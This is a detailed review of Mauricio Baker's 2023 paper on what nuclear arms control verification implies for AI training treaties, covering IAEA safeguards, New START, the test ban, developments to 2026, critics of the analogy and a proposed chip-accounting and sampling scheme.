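# Mauricio Baker's "Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties"

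## The paper and the nuclear inspections it studies

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Mauricio Baker, was published in April 2023. It studies verification, which is how states check each other's compliance with agreements, in nuclear arms control and considers what that experience implies for possible agreements on artificial intelligence. Baker worried that problems with verification might cause an AI treaty to fail even if governments could agree on the rules. A state that cannot tell whether its rivals are cheating has less reason to restrain itself, but verification intrusive enough to reassure it may expose industrial or military secrets.

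Baker listed Stanford University as his affiliation on the paper, but did most of the research as an independent contractor for OpenAI's Policy Research Team. He noted that the views in it were not necessarily OpenAI's. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Mauricio Baker*, he later spent two years at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and now does doctoral research at Oxford on the oversight of AI hardware.

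The AI half of the study covers only rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips, and only one way of checking compliance, which relies on features built into the chips. One of Baker's sample rules would stop the training of a large model once its capacity for cyberattack reached a certain level on an agreed benchmark. He took no position on whether such a rule would be wise. He also set aside other reasons negotiations might fail, such as international tension or a lack of political will, so his argument, if it works, removes only one of several obstacles to an agreement.

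Nuclear weapons were the obvious case to study because there are few others. They have been subject to international verification for more than fifty years, and over a dozen agreements require it. Outside nuclear arms control, Baker counted two major post-war agreements that require verification, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned.

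### Three families of agreement

Nonproliferation treaties commit states without nuclear weapons never to make them. The most important is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, when the world recognised five nuclear powers. Members other than those five must accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors track uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track. Nuclear power complicates inspection because it depends on the same materials and much of the same equipment. For example, an operator can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make bomb material.

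Under the standard inspection contract, known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each, and IAEA staff visit to check the accounts against what is there. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon with it. They aim to detect any loss of a "significant quantity", the agency's estimate of what one bomb needs, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could need several times less. The agency's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

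The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made another kind of agreement, which limited the number or type of weapons they kept ready for use. They verified the first of these agreements, made in 1972, by national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring tools such as satellites and radar. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Three later treaties provided for much more verification: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles; START I of 1991; and New START of 2010, which capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side. The two sides exchanged data on the location of every missile and bomber covered by each treaty, and each side could make a fixed number of inspections a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty.

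The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked the number of warheads. The host country declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. A soft cover over the warheads let the inspectors count them without learning their design.

Test bans depend on instruments far from the explosion. The organisation set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has been building a network of some 300 stations, which pick up seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles. Analysts locate a blast from its waves much as they would locate the epicentre of an earthquake, and they trace particles to their source by running a model of the winds backwards. The treaty has never entered into force, because 44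 named countries must ratify it and some have not. The stations operate anyway, but the on-site inspections that the treaty provides for do not take place.

### How inspectors check a declaration

Nuclear inspections are built on states' own reports. Baker argued that even a false declaration helps inspectors catch cheating, because it commits the state to a detailed story, which is easier to disprove. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

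At declared sites, inspectors mostly count, weigh and measure items, sometimes with just a tape measure. They also use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to catch subtler cheating, and they compare each building with its reported floor plan. Because they cannot stay all year, they leave seals and cameras behind. If a seal is intact, or the footage shows nobody touching the containers, the last count still holds. Serial numbers and other hard-to-forge identifiers stop a host from replacing a missing item with another.

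Random sampling lets inspectors check a store without carefully measuring every container. Suppose that a store has *N* containers, that someone has taken material from *r* of them, and that inspectors carefully measure *n* chosen at random. The chance that they measure at least one of the altered containers is roughly 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. With 1,000 containers, 50 of them altered, measuring about 45 gives a 90 per cent chance of detection. If only five were altered, inspectors would have to measure about 370 for the same chance. The IAEA therefore takes quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large losses from a few, and sensitive measurements of a small random sample to find small losses from many. For the most dangerous material, it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

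The superpowers used perimeter monitoring at three missile assembly plants. About thirty foreign monitors lived beside each plant. Without going inside, they watched its fence and examined anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

All of these methods assume that a country has declared the site. Satellites, spies, whistleblowers or a suspicious pattern of purchases can point to a secret one, but inspectors then need a way to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The most powerful is the challenge inspection, in which they visit a suspected site whether or not it has been declared. They can wipe surfaces there with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for particles of nuclear material.

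### The record up to 2023

Baker found that the strongest widely used system in each of the three families had no known major failure. However, cheaters had seldom tested these systems, which makes the finding less reassuring.

The strongest nonproliferation system combines a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement introduced in the 1990s that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while under an Additional Protocol. Iran was the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying a Protocol, though it denies having pursued one then. Inspectors sampled three suspect Iranian sites and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. The system can be slow. In its statement for 2021, the IAEA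 had still not determined whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force were free of undeclared activity.

Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have attempted the worst possible breach, keeping forces far above the limits. The three treaties with inspections led to one allegation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which had by then been in development for about five years. Baker tentatively judged American monitoring adequate, because the missile may not have been recognisable as a violation until late in its tests, and because Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 five years after the accusation. That is a fairly generous reading, though the violation was discovered before it gave Russia much of an advantage. The treaty collapsed in 2019, which *Negotiating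 Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes in significant part to the parties' failure to make full use of the commission they had created for such disputes.

The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The Vela incident, a suspected explosion in 1979 and the most significant possible violation of a test ban, happened before the network existed.

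Older and weaker systems did worse. Comprehensive safeguards agreements on their own served their intended purpose well. Baker found that in about fifty years, no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while such agreements were in force, and the IAEA did not notice. None of the four had a bomb when its programme was discovered. Other secret programmes may never have been discovered. Baker thought there were probably few, because a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has reason to let others know about it. Even so, of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce theirs.

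### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

A failure in Iraq led to changes in the inspection system. Iraq was a member of the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. The programme came close to success, and outsiders discovered it only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991, after which the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers there far beyond the usual ones.

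After the international backlash to its invasion of Kuwait, Iraq also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards, a diversion that audits of declared material are meant to catch. It dropped the plan when coalition bombs happened to destroy other equipment it needed. Nobody knows whether the inspectors would have raised the alarm in time.

Negotiators drew up the template for comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s. Baker collected four explanations from later experts for why they left this gap, but warns that most of these experts cite little evidence. According to these explanations, negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them. They thought most states would find it too difficult to build a complete chain of plants for producing nuclear material. They knew of no good way for the IAEA to find hidden sites. They also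 believed that governments would refuse to give inspectors free access to their territory. According to an IAEA history, states of the period would have seen even short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

The template did allow special inspections, which could in principle take place at undeclared sites. But the IAEA reserved them for cases where it already had credible evidence of a violation, so it hardly ever used them. It did not conduct one when Israel bombed a building in Syria and the press speculated that the building had housed a reactor.

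Baker concluded that the negotiators had relied on fragile assumptions and built a system that was hard to amend. He acknowledged that this is easier to say in hindsight, since before Iraq, no secret programme in a non-nuclear member of the NPT was known to have got far.

The IAEA decided that its existing agreements already permitted things it had not been doing, such as requiring design information earlier and taking environmental samples, so part of the gap had been a matter of habit. Mayhew and colleagues likewise describe the old focus on declared sites as a practical matter; one of them, Laura Rockwood, was the principal author of the Model Additional Protocol. That protocol gave the IAEA new powers, but its board didn't approve it until 1997, six years after the discovery. States that adopt it must report much more, including centrifuge manufacture and research that uses no nuclear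 material, and must admit inspectors to the places they report, generally at 24 hours' notice.

Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, summed up the influence of the Iraq episode: "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The Protocol also gives inspectors some access to locations a state has not reported. They begin there with environmental samples, and may look around and take other measurements if the samples don't settle the question. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at adjacent locations or in some other way. Each government must adopt the Protocol separately. More than half of the NPT's non-nuclear members had done so when Baker wrote, but many had not.

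Wider access helps inspectors only if they know where to look, and Baker found that the IAEA depends heavily on others for this. It has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared facilities. He examined the four states where the agency had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it was using exceptional post-war powers rather than its ordinary procedures. Baker concluded that such tips appear to be irreplaceable, and every expert he read who addressed the matter shared this view. He acknowledged as a limitation that almost all of the evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force.

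Intelligence services and international inspectors depend on each other. An intelligence service has national interests and cannot easily reveal its methods, so other governments may dismiss its accusations. They find it harder to dismiss swab samples taken by an international inspector. But no treaty obliges the services to share what they know. In Syria's case, the IAEA received the tip about the reactor after the site had been bombed.

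### New START, Iran and the test ban since 2023

Much has happened to these inspection systems since Baker wrote the paper, and most of it has been bad. The question about each event is whether inspectors missed something or governments stopped them from looking.

New START ended by political decision. The two sides agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its part in both inspections and data exchange (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). The United States responded by withholding its own data. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year. Washington did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). In late September 2026 there was still no replacement, and the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday"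 (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

The suspension showed how much satellites and spies can detect on their own. The U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on any large scale in 2024, a year without inspections or Russian data. It could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department thought inspections and data would have been "uniquely valuable" in reducing this doubt, though they would not have removed it entirely. This suggests that remote monitoring is enough to expose a large breach of such a treaty, and that inspections mainly help detect small ones.

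In Iran, the obstacle is that the government is refusing access in the middle of a war. Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol before Baker wrote, though its basic safeguards obligations remained. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them since, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran justifies its refusal by citing security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, and the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European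 Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

The IAEA knows where the bombed sites in Iran are but cannot get in, and an audit quickly goes out of date once inspectors lose access. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's highly enriched uranium dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. Inspectors know even less about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it one day before the June 2025 war, and inspectors have neither visited it nor confirmed its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

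Only the dispute over Chinese nuclear testing raises the possibility that a strong system has failed to detect something. *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration has been holding quiet talks with Beijing amid doubts about China's compliance with the test ban. The suspected tests are "decoupled", meaning that they take place in an underground cavity that muffles the seismic signal. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such a test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The decision to run this experiment suggests that current monitoring is weak at detecting small, muffled blasts.

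The charge that China has exploited it is unproven. Rombach and Wirth treat it as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis for the German research institute SWP. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, presents China as having kept its moratorium on testing for thirty years. If the charge is true, it would be the first known major failure of the test-ban network, and Baker's summary of the record would need correcting. An inspection team with drills and radiation detectors might settle the matter, but the treaty that would authorize such an inspection is not in force.

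## The argument that AI treaties could be verified

Baker argued that, with certain preparations, most of the foreseeable difficulties in verifying compliance with rules on very large AI training runs would be ones that nuclear agreements had already overcome.

Baker's argument starts with chips because, of the three things developers need to train a model (algorithms, data and chips), chips are the easiest for outsiders to track. Under the kind of treaty he envisioned, the specialised chips used in large training runs would have to contain on-chip mechanisms that help show how the chips were used, such as an activity log that reveals any attempt to alter it. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were present and unaltered, and verifiers would then use the mechanisms to check that the training had followed the rules. Baker's evidence that this might be technically possible came from ongoing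 research, above all a proposal that Yonadav Shavit published at about the same time.

Baker then looked to nuclear negotiations to find out what objections governments would raise. He identified eleven pressures on the negotiators. Some were broad, such as the wish to protect secrets or limit costs, and others were specific. For example, the chief US negotiator of New START suggested that the treaty required the two sides to share missile test data because some senators mistakenly thought this would help with verification.

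Baker set aside six of the eleven problems because they were less likely to cause serious trouble or because the preparations he proposes would already solve them. Privacy is one of the six, since inspectors would visit data centres, not homes. He grouped the remaining five into three obstacles: secrecy and security, direct cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent.

The six also include effectiveness, or whether the system would catch cheats. Baker assumed that designers would preserve it while reducing the system's drawbacks. This is a strong assumption, because a cheap and discreet inspection usually reveals less. He anticipated a related complaint, that studying the politics of nuclear treaties cannot reveal technical problems specific to AI. He answered that the known technical problems mostly concerned making verification private and efficient, which his preparations covered,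 rather than making it possible at all.

### Secrecy and cost

Baker argued that preparation would make each of the three obstacles "manageable". He defined a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear verification system "faced a similar or greater difficulty, yet it was adopted and successful". One example is enough to meet this definition, even if many other negotiations failed over the same difficulty.

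Companies and governments that use AI chips might fear that verification would help spies and saboteurs, because they would have to report where their chips were, admit inspectors, and install mechanisms designed to reveal something about their work. Baker gives strong precedents for reporting locations. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear missiles.

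States have also allowed inspectors near their secrets. IAEA staff and cameras operate near centrifuges with sensitive designs, though the cameras do not transmit live pictures off-site. Under New START, foreign inspectors worked beside warheads hidden only by a soft cover. As of 1998, the IAEA knew of no substantiated leak of its confidential inspection data since 1970, according to an agency report Baker quoted.

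These precedents show that governments can tolerate foreign inspectors on site, but not that a chip can report what it computed without revealing secrets. Baker's conclusion is conditional on someone developing a method for this. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that might help. One party runs an agreed program on its private data and shares only the result, in a form that lets the other party confirm that the right program ran on the right data. If this worked for large training runs, rivals could reveal less than they did in nuclear inspections, which depended on people looking at sensitive objects.

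Direct costs would come from building the mechanisms into chips, inspecting the chips, and any computing power the mechanisms used. Baker estimated that inspections would cost less than the nuclear nonproliferation inspections states had accepted, or very roughly the same, provided that consumer chips could not be used to get around the rules. He was less definite about manufacturing and computing costs, writing that further research and narrow rules "could theoretically" keep them low enough.

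### Starting with an incomplete system

A government could object to foreign inspectors in its data centres because its laws do not allow them and no country has ever admitted any. Baker suggests starting with a modest verification system, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The first IAEA system covered only research and experimental reactors, because many states resisted inspection. The IAEA extended it to all declared nuclear facilities in a state during the 1960s, and to undeclared facilities in many states in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

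The superpowers also expanded verification in stages. They first relied on satellites alone, then added inspections of intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty, and then of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher, under START I.

Improvements came fastest where inspectors already had some of the authority they needed. In the 1990s the IAEA could adopt some changes, such as using new technology during inspections, by majority vote. Other changes, including widening the scope of inspections, needed approval from national legislatures. These took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

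Baker therefore recommended two preparations, which he called "tall orders". Researchers should develop secure, acceptably priced ways to check hardware without exposing private information. Governments should set up an early verification system, which can be incomplete if they can strengthen it quickly once there is political will.

The nuclear record also shows the risks of building a verification system gradually. Governments strengthened the IAEA's older system only after Iraq had come close to a bomb. An incomplete verification system for AI might likewise not be improved until after a frightening failure. Baker acknowledged that flexible powers also carry a risk. Negotiators in the early 1970s worried that governments might use flexibility to weaken inspections.

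Governments can also let a verification system lapse, as they did with New START, the treaty behind Baker's precedent of inspecting covered warheads. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers the treaty-based approach of the superpower era unlikely to work in a world of three nuclear "peers". The precedent still supports Baker's argument, since he needs only to show that rivals once accepted such inspections and that they worked. But a plan to strengthen an AI verification system over decades depends on governments keeping it going in the meantime.

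### How nuclear weapons compare with AI

In an appendix, Baker compared the two verification problems and listed six similarities. Much of the equipment has both legitimate and forbidden uses, so inspectors must be able to catch misuse at a late stage. The equipment involves sensitive information even when its owner obeys the rules. Both companies and governments carry out activities that a treaty might restrict. An agreement could have two parties or many. A state might see so much to gain from cheating that verification would have to withstand a major national effort to conceal it. Verified accounts of a physical item are useful in both cases, uranium in one and high-end AI chips in the other.

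The roles of private companies in nuclear technology and AI are only loosely similar. IAEA safeguards apply to many private nuclear energy firms. But McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments developed nuclear weapons and closely guard them, whereas private industry leads in AI.

Baker also listed four differences between nuclear weapons and AI. One favours AI verification, because the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while uranium and the plants that process it are more widespread. Another is that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI were still speculative when Baker wrote. He thought states would probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI while it remained a low security priority,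 though this might change.

Governments now take AI somewhat more seriously, but not entirely in a way that helps Baker's case. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in government rhetoric. In one of its examples, a US commission recommended in 2024 a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A government that takes AI more seriously may be more willing to pay for inspections, or more determined to win the race.

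The other two differences matter most, because they affect whether inspectors could establish that a violation had occurred. AI has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling, which works because centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles. If a state removed its chips before an inspection, inspectors might find an empty hall with a large electricity supply and be unable to tell what the hall had been used for.

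Nuclear inspectors also never had to verify how anyone used software or computer chips. The violations they looked for left physical differences, such as an extra warhead or a missing can of plutonium. START I required different types of missile to have distinguishing features so inspectors could tell them apart. A chip does not look different after training a forbidden model. Verifiers would have to work out what it had computed, perhaps with only limited access to the code, the hardware and the model. So although the nuclear record is good evidence of what governments will tolerate, it is poor evidence that on-chip mechanisms would work.

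Baker left open how AI verification would compare with nuclear verification in how much equipment inspectors would have to cover and how much sensitive information they would need to see. These questions correspond to the obstacles of cost and secrecy, which he treated in his main argument as manageable with preparation. In the appendix, however, he called it unclear whether AI verification would be affordable, or could protect industrial secrets as well as nuclear inspections do.

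### Critics of the comparison

Many writers object that nuclear technology and AI are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases this objection mainly on AI being a general-purpose technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and concluded that the analogy can be useful without close similarity, for example as a warning against approaches that failed. Hatz calls Baker's argument a "counterpoint" to scepticism about verification.

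That defence does not quite cover Baker's main claim. He used nuclear inspections as evidence that governments could accept something comparable for AI, so the two kinds of inspection must at least be similarly intrusive, expensive and legally novel. His narrow scope helps, because rules on training with thousands of specialised chips would leave most uses of a general-purpose technology alone.

The nuclear-policy writer Ankit Panda and the international relations scholar Christopher David LaRoche raised a more specific difference in Foreign Affairs. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they argue that the nuclear world has nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The passage is about the analogy in general and does not name Baker. He could reply that his rules would apply during training, before there is a finished model to release,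 and that he never expected chip-based verification to address every important risk. Still, counting chips does little about a model that someone has already published or stolen.

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Baker's proposal is compatible with starting at home. Under nuclear agreements, states could report their material because they had first required domestic operators to track it, and they would presumably need to do the same for chips.

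Panda and James McKeon's essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) makes a criticism that bears more closely on Baker's method. They distinguish the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programmes from arms control between states, and complain that writers on AI "appear to flow freely between both". They do not name Baker here, and he described the two systems separately, but his definition of "manageable" allows him to take a precedent from either.

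An AI treaty between the United States and China might require accounts of chips across both countries, including chips used for military work. The IAEA keeps national accounts of nuclear material, but mainly in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Under their later treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union reported all the weapons covered and let each other's inspectors check the reports, even close to missile and warhead secrets. But those treaties did not count equipment that civilian industry also uses. The nuclear powers volunteered some of their commercial plants for IAEA safeguards, to reassure other countries that accepting inspection would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. Such an AI treaty would go further, because it would have to account for the same equipment in both a rival's civilian industry and its armed forces.

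In Baker's favor, the IAEA system faced objections about secrecy, cost and sovereignty all at once, and negotiators settled them by compromise. But no system faced the hardest version of every obstacle together. Precedents for overcoming each one separately don't show that governments could overcome all three in one agreement. If governments had an independent four-in-five chance of overcoming each obstacle, their chance of overcoming all three would be only about one in two.

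In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives a reason to think that the obstacles are not independent. Verification that provides more assurance can expose more secrets, and measures to protect those secrets leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Better AI analysis does not resolve the conflict, because it helps a rival both detect violations and infer secrets from the same records. Daley takes the basic trade-off from research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman and does not mention Baker when describing it, but it is a reason to doubt Baker's practice of considering the obstacles one at a time.

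Daley's main historical example is a dispute over a comprehensive test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than results of technical calculations. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification.

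Under Baker's test, "manageable" means only that some system succeeded, so failures like this one don't count. The episode also complicates his case for starting small. In 1963, governments banned the nuclear tests they could check from a distance, but they did not conclude a treaty against all underground tests until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force.

Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and Daley doubts that a state expecting a lasting monopoly on advanced AI would want restraint at all. Baker partly addressed this criticism in his caveats, which set political obstacles aside from the start. Panda and McKeon agree with him that technical work should begin before a political opportunity appears.

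Daley's trade-off between assurance and secrecy is harder to set aside, because it is part of verification itself. Baker's best reply is the hardware research he recommended, since a check that protected private information would let a rival learn more about compliance without learning more secrets. That research was unfinished when he wrote, and he described his conclusion as "qualified optimism".

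## How AI chips would be counted and inspected

On-chip mechanisms are of little use if a government can train a forbidden model on chips that nobody else knows about. In an appendix, Baker therefore described how inspectors could do chip accounting, or keeping a verified record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and whether anyone has altered them. He offered this as an illustration, not a policy suggestion, to show that inspectors could check such a record mainly with methods that had already worked under nuclear treaties.

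Under the agreement Baker imagined, every cutting-edge AI chip would have a unique identifier and any other features the treaty required. States would report each chip's identifier, specifications and location to an international organisation. They would also report the machines that make the chips. Chips would be allowed only in fabs (chip factories), data centres, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. Any large collection of chips elsewhere would violate the agreement, whatever it was used for.

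Baker paired each way of cheating with several checks. In general terms, there are four:

| Violation | Checks |
|---|---|
| Secret production | Meters on chip-making machines; suppliers' sales records; monitors at the gates of fabs; inspections for unreported machines; satellites and challenge inspections for unreported fabs |
| Diversion from a declared site | Inspections of randomly chosen chips; cameras at sites and in transit; inspectors present when old chips are destroyed |
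| Hidden use | Satellites; sales records for data-centre equipment; challenge inspections; chip counts and floor-plan checks at declared data centres |
| Tampering | Close examination of randomly chosen chips; cameras |

To check for diversion, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from a data centre's list and ask the operator to show them the matching chips. Sites would have to hold each chip for a minimum period after delivery, so that inspectors had a fair chance of finding it. They could check for tampering on the same visit. Baker would also use interviews and tips from insiders, and would make many of the inspections unannounced.

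### Finding out what a chip was used for

Inspectors who know where a chip is would still need to find out what it has been used to train. For that, Baker relied on a scheme proposed by Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. At random moments, software built into the chip would pause it and copy the model weights in its memory, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would keep a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy. In Shavit's worked example, each chip does this about once every ten days.

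The developer would also keep a transcript of the training: the data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would need to know that this transcript showed how the weights on the chip were really produced. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so they would repeat a few short stretches, starting from one saved version and checking that they ended up close to the next. They would do this on computers that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. The inspectors would learn whether the transcript was genuine and whether the training had obeyed the rules, without seeing the data or the model.

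The rest of the scheme depends on the register of chips, because inspectors need a complete list to draw a fair sample. Shavit would start the list at the fabs. In 2023, fewer than two dozen fabs in the world could make chips of the necessary quality. Monitors would follow each batch from the fab through packaging to the final owner, whose name would go into a directory.

Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a way of checking transcripts that was both affordable and provably hard to fool, and that researchers had already defeated an earlier method designed for a similar but easier problem. Shavit also noted that there was no straightforward way to distinguish training from other work done on AI chips, such as climate modelling. Until someone found a way to do so, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that their owners submitted for monitoring.

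Shavit also assumed that a determined state could break the security features of a chip in its possession. The scheme therefore needs inspectors, even though chips could in theory send in their own logs. Most attacks on hardware cause physical damage that is very hard to hide from someone who examines the chip.

### Layers of defence

Baker counted at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. At least two checks covered each way of getting chips to an undeclared place, two more covered each way of keeping or using them there, and human sources were the fifth layer. He counted inspections, cameras and human sources as three layers of defence against tampering. He tentatively considered the system highly reliable.

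The number of layers is a good guide to how likely a violation is to be caught only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the five has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. A violation would get past all five about 3 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but 25 per cent of the time if four of them depend on the same thing and fail together.

Many of Baker's checks depend on access to the territory of the inspected state, which admits the inspectors and can interfere with the cameras, meters and gate monitors. When Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites, the IAEA lost all such checks there at once. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice. Shavit compares it to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

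Shavit raises the possibility that a chipmaker might collude with its own government to disable the chips' logging. This would be more dangerous than a failure that is easier to detect. Inspectors looking for signs of tampering might find none, because nobody had altered the chips after they left the fab. Cameras in data centres would not help either.

Other layers depend less on the inspected country. Satellites and spies do not need its permission, and suppliers' records are often held in another country because few companies can supply the industry. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. However, they add that China has an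 emerging supply chain of its own. For chips made entirely in China, the supplier's records would come from the country under inspection.

Baker makes a stronger case for detecting hidden chips than for detecting tampering. A country hiding a data centre would have to evade satellites and foreign intelligence as well as inspectors. Two of the three layers of protection against tampering operate inside the host's buildings, and if both failed, only human sources would be left.

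### How many chips inspectors would examine

Baker's estimate of the cost of inspection rests on a formula for random sampling, a slight variant of one that Shavit had proposed:

*n* = *F* × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *n* is the number of chips that inspectors examine in a year, *F* is the number of times a year they repeat the check, and *p* is their desired chance of catching a violation. *M* is the number of chips needed for a serious violation, and *N* is the number of chips on the register. The reasoning is the same as for sampling a store of nuclear material. Each random pick has a 1 − *M*/*N* chance of missing the violation, and inspectors need enough picks to bring the chance that all of them miss down to 1 − *p*.

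Baker wanted a 90 per cent chance of detection from one check a year. He assumed that a serious violation would use between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. For comparison, Google had trained its PaLM language model on about 6,000 chips over two months. He set the total number of chips, *N*, at 2.5 billion, far more than existed. Inspectors would then have to examine about 576,000 chips a year to catch a violation using 10,000, or about 58,000 to catch one using 100,000.

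Baker estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, assuming that it takes an inventory at 80 per cent of some 700 facilities and examines 250 items at each. By that estimate, chip inspections would involve between 0.4 and about 4 times as many items. Baker counted anything less than ten times the nuclear figure as lower or "roughly similar". The number of visits also looked manageable, since the IAEA makes about 2,900 inspections a year and there were an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres, many of them without cutting-edge AI chips.

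When *M* is much smaller than *N*, the share of chips that inspectors must examine for a 90 per cent chance of detection is about 2.3/*M*, however many chips there are. For a violation using 10,000 chips, that is 0.023 per cent, or about one chip in 4,300. For 1,000 chips it is 0.23 per cent, and for 100 it is 2.3 per cent. The inspectors' workload therefore depends heavily on the smallest violation they need to catch.

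The number of chip examinations needed depends heavily on the size of the training runs inspectors want to catch. Shavit estimates that in a world with ten million H100s, powerful AI chips made by Nvidia, inspectors would need about 2.4 million examinations a year to catch every forbidden training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days. They would need only 58 a year to catch runs about 40,000 times larger.

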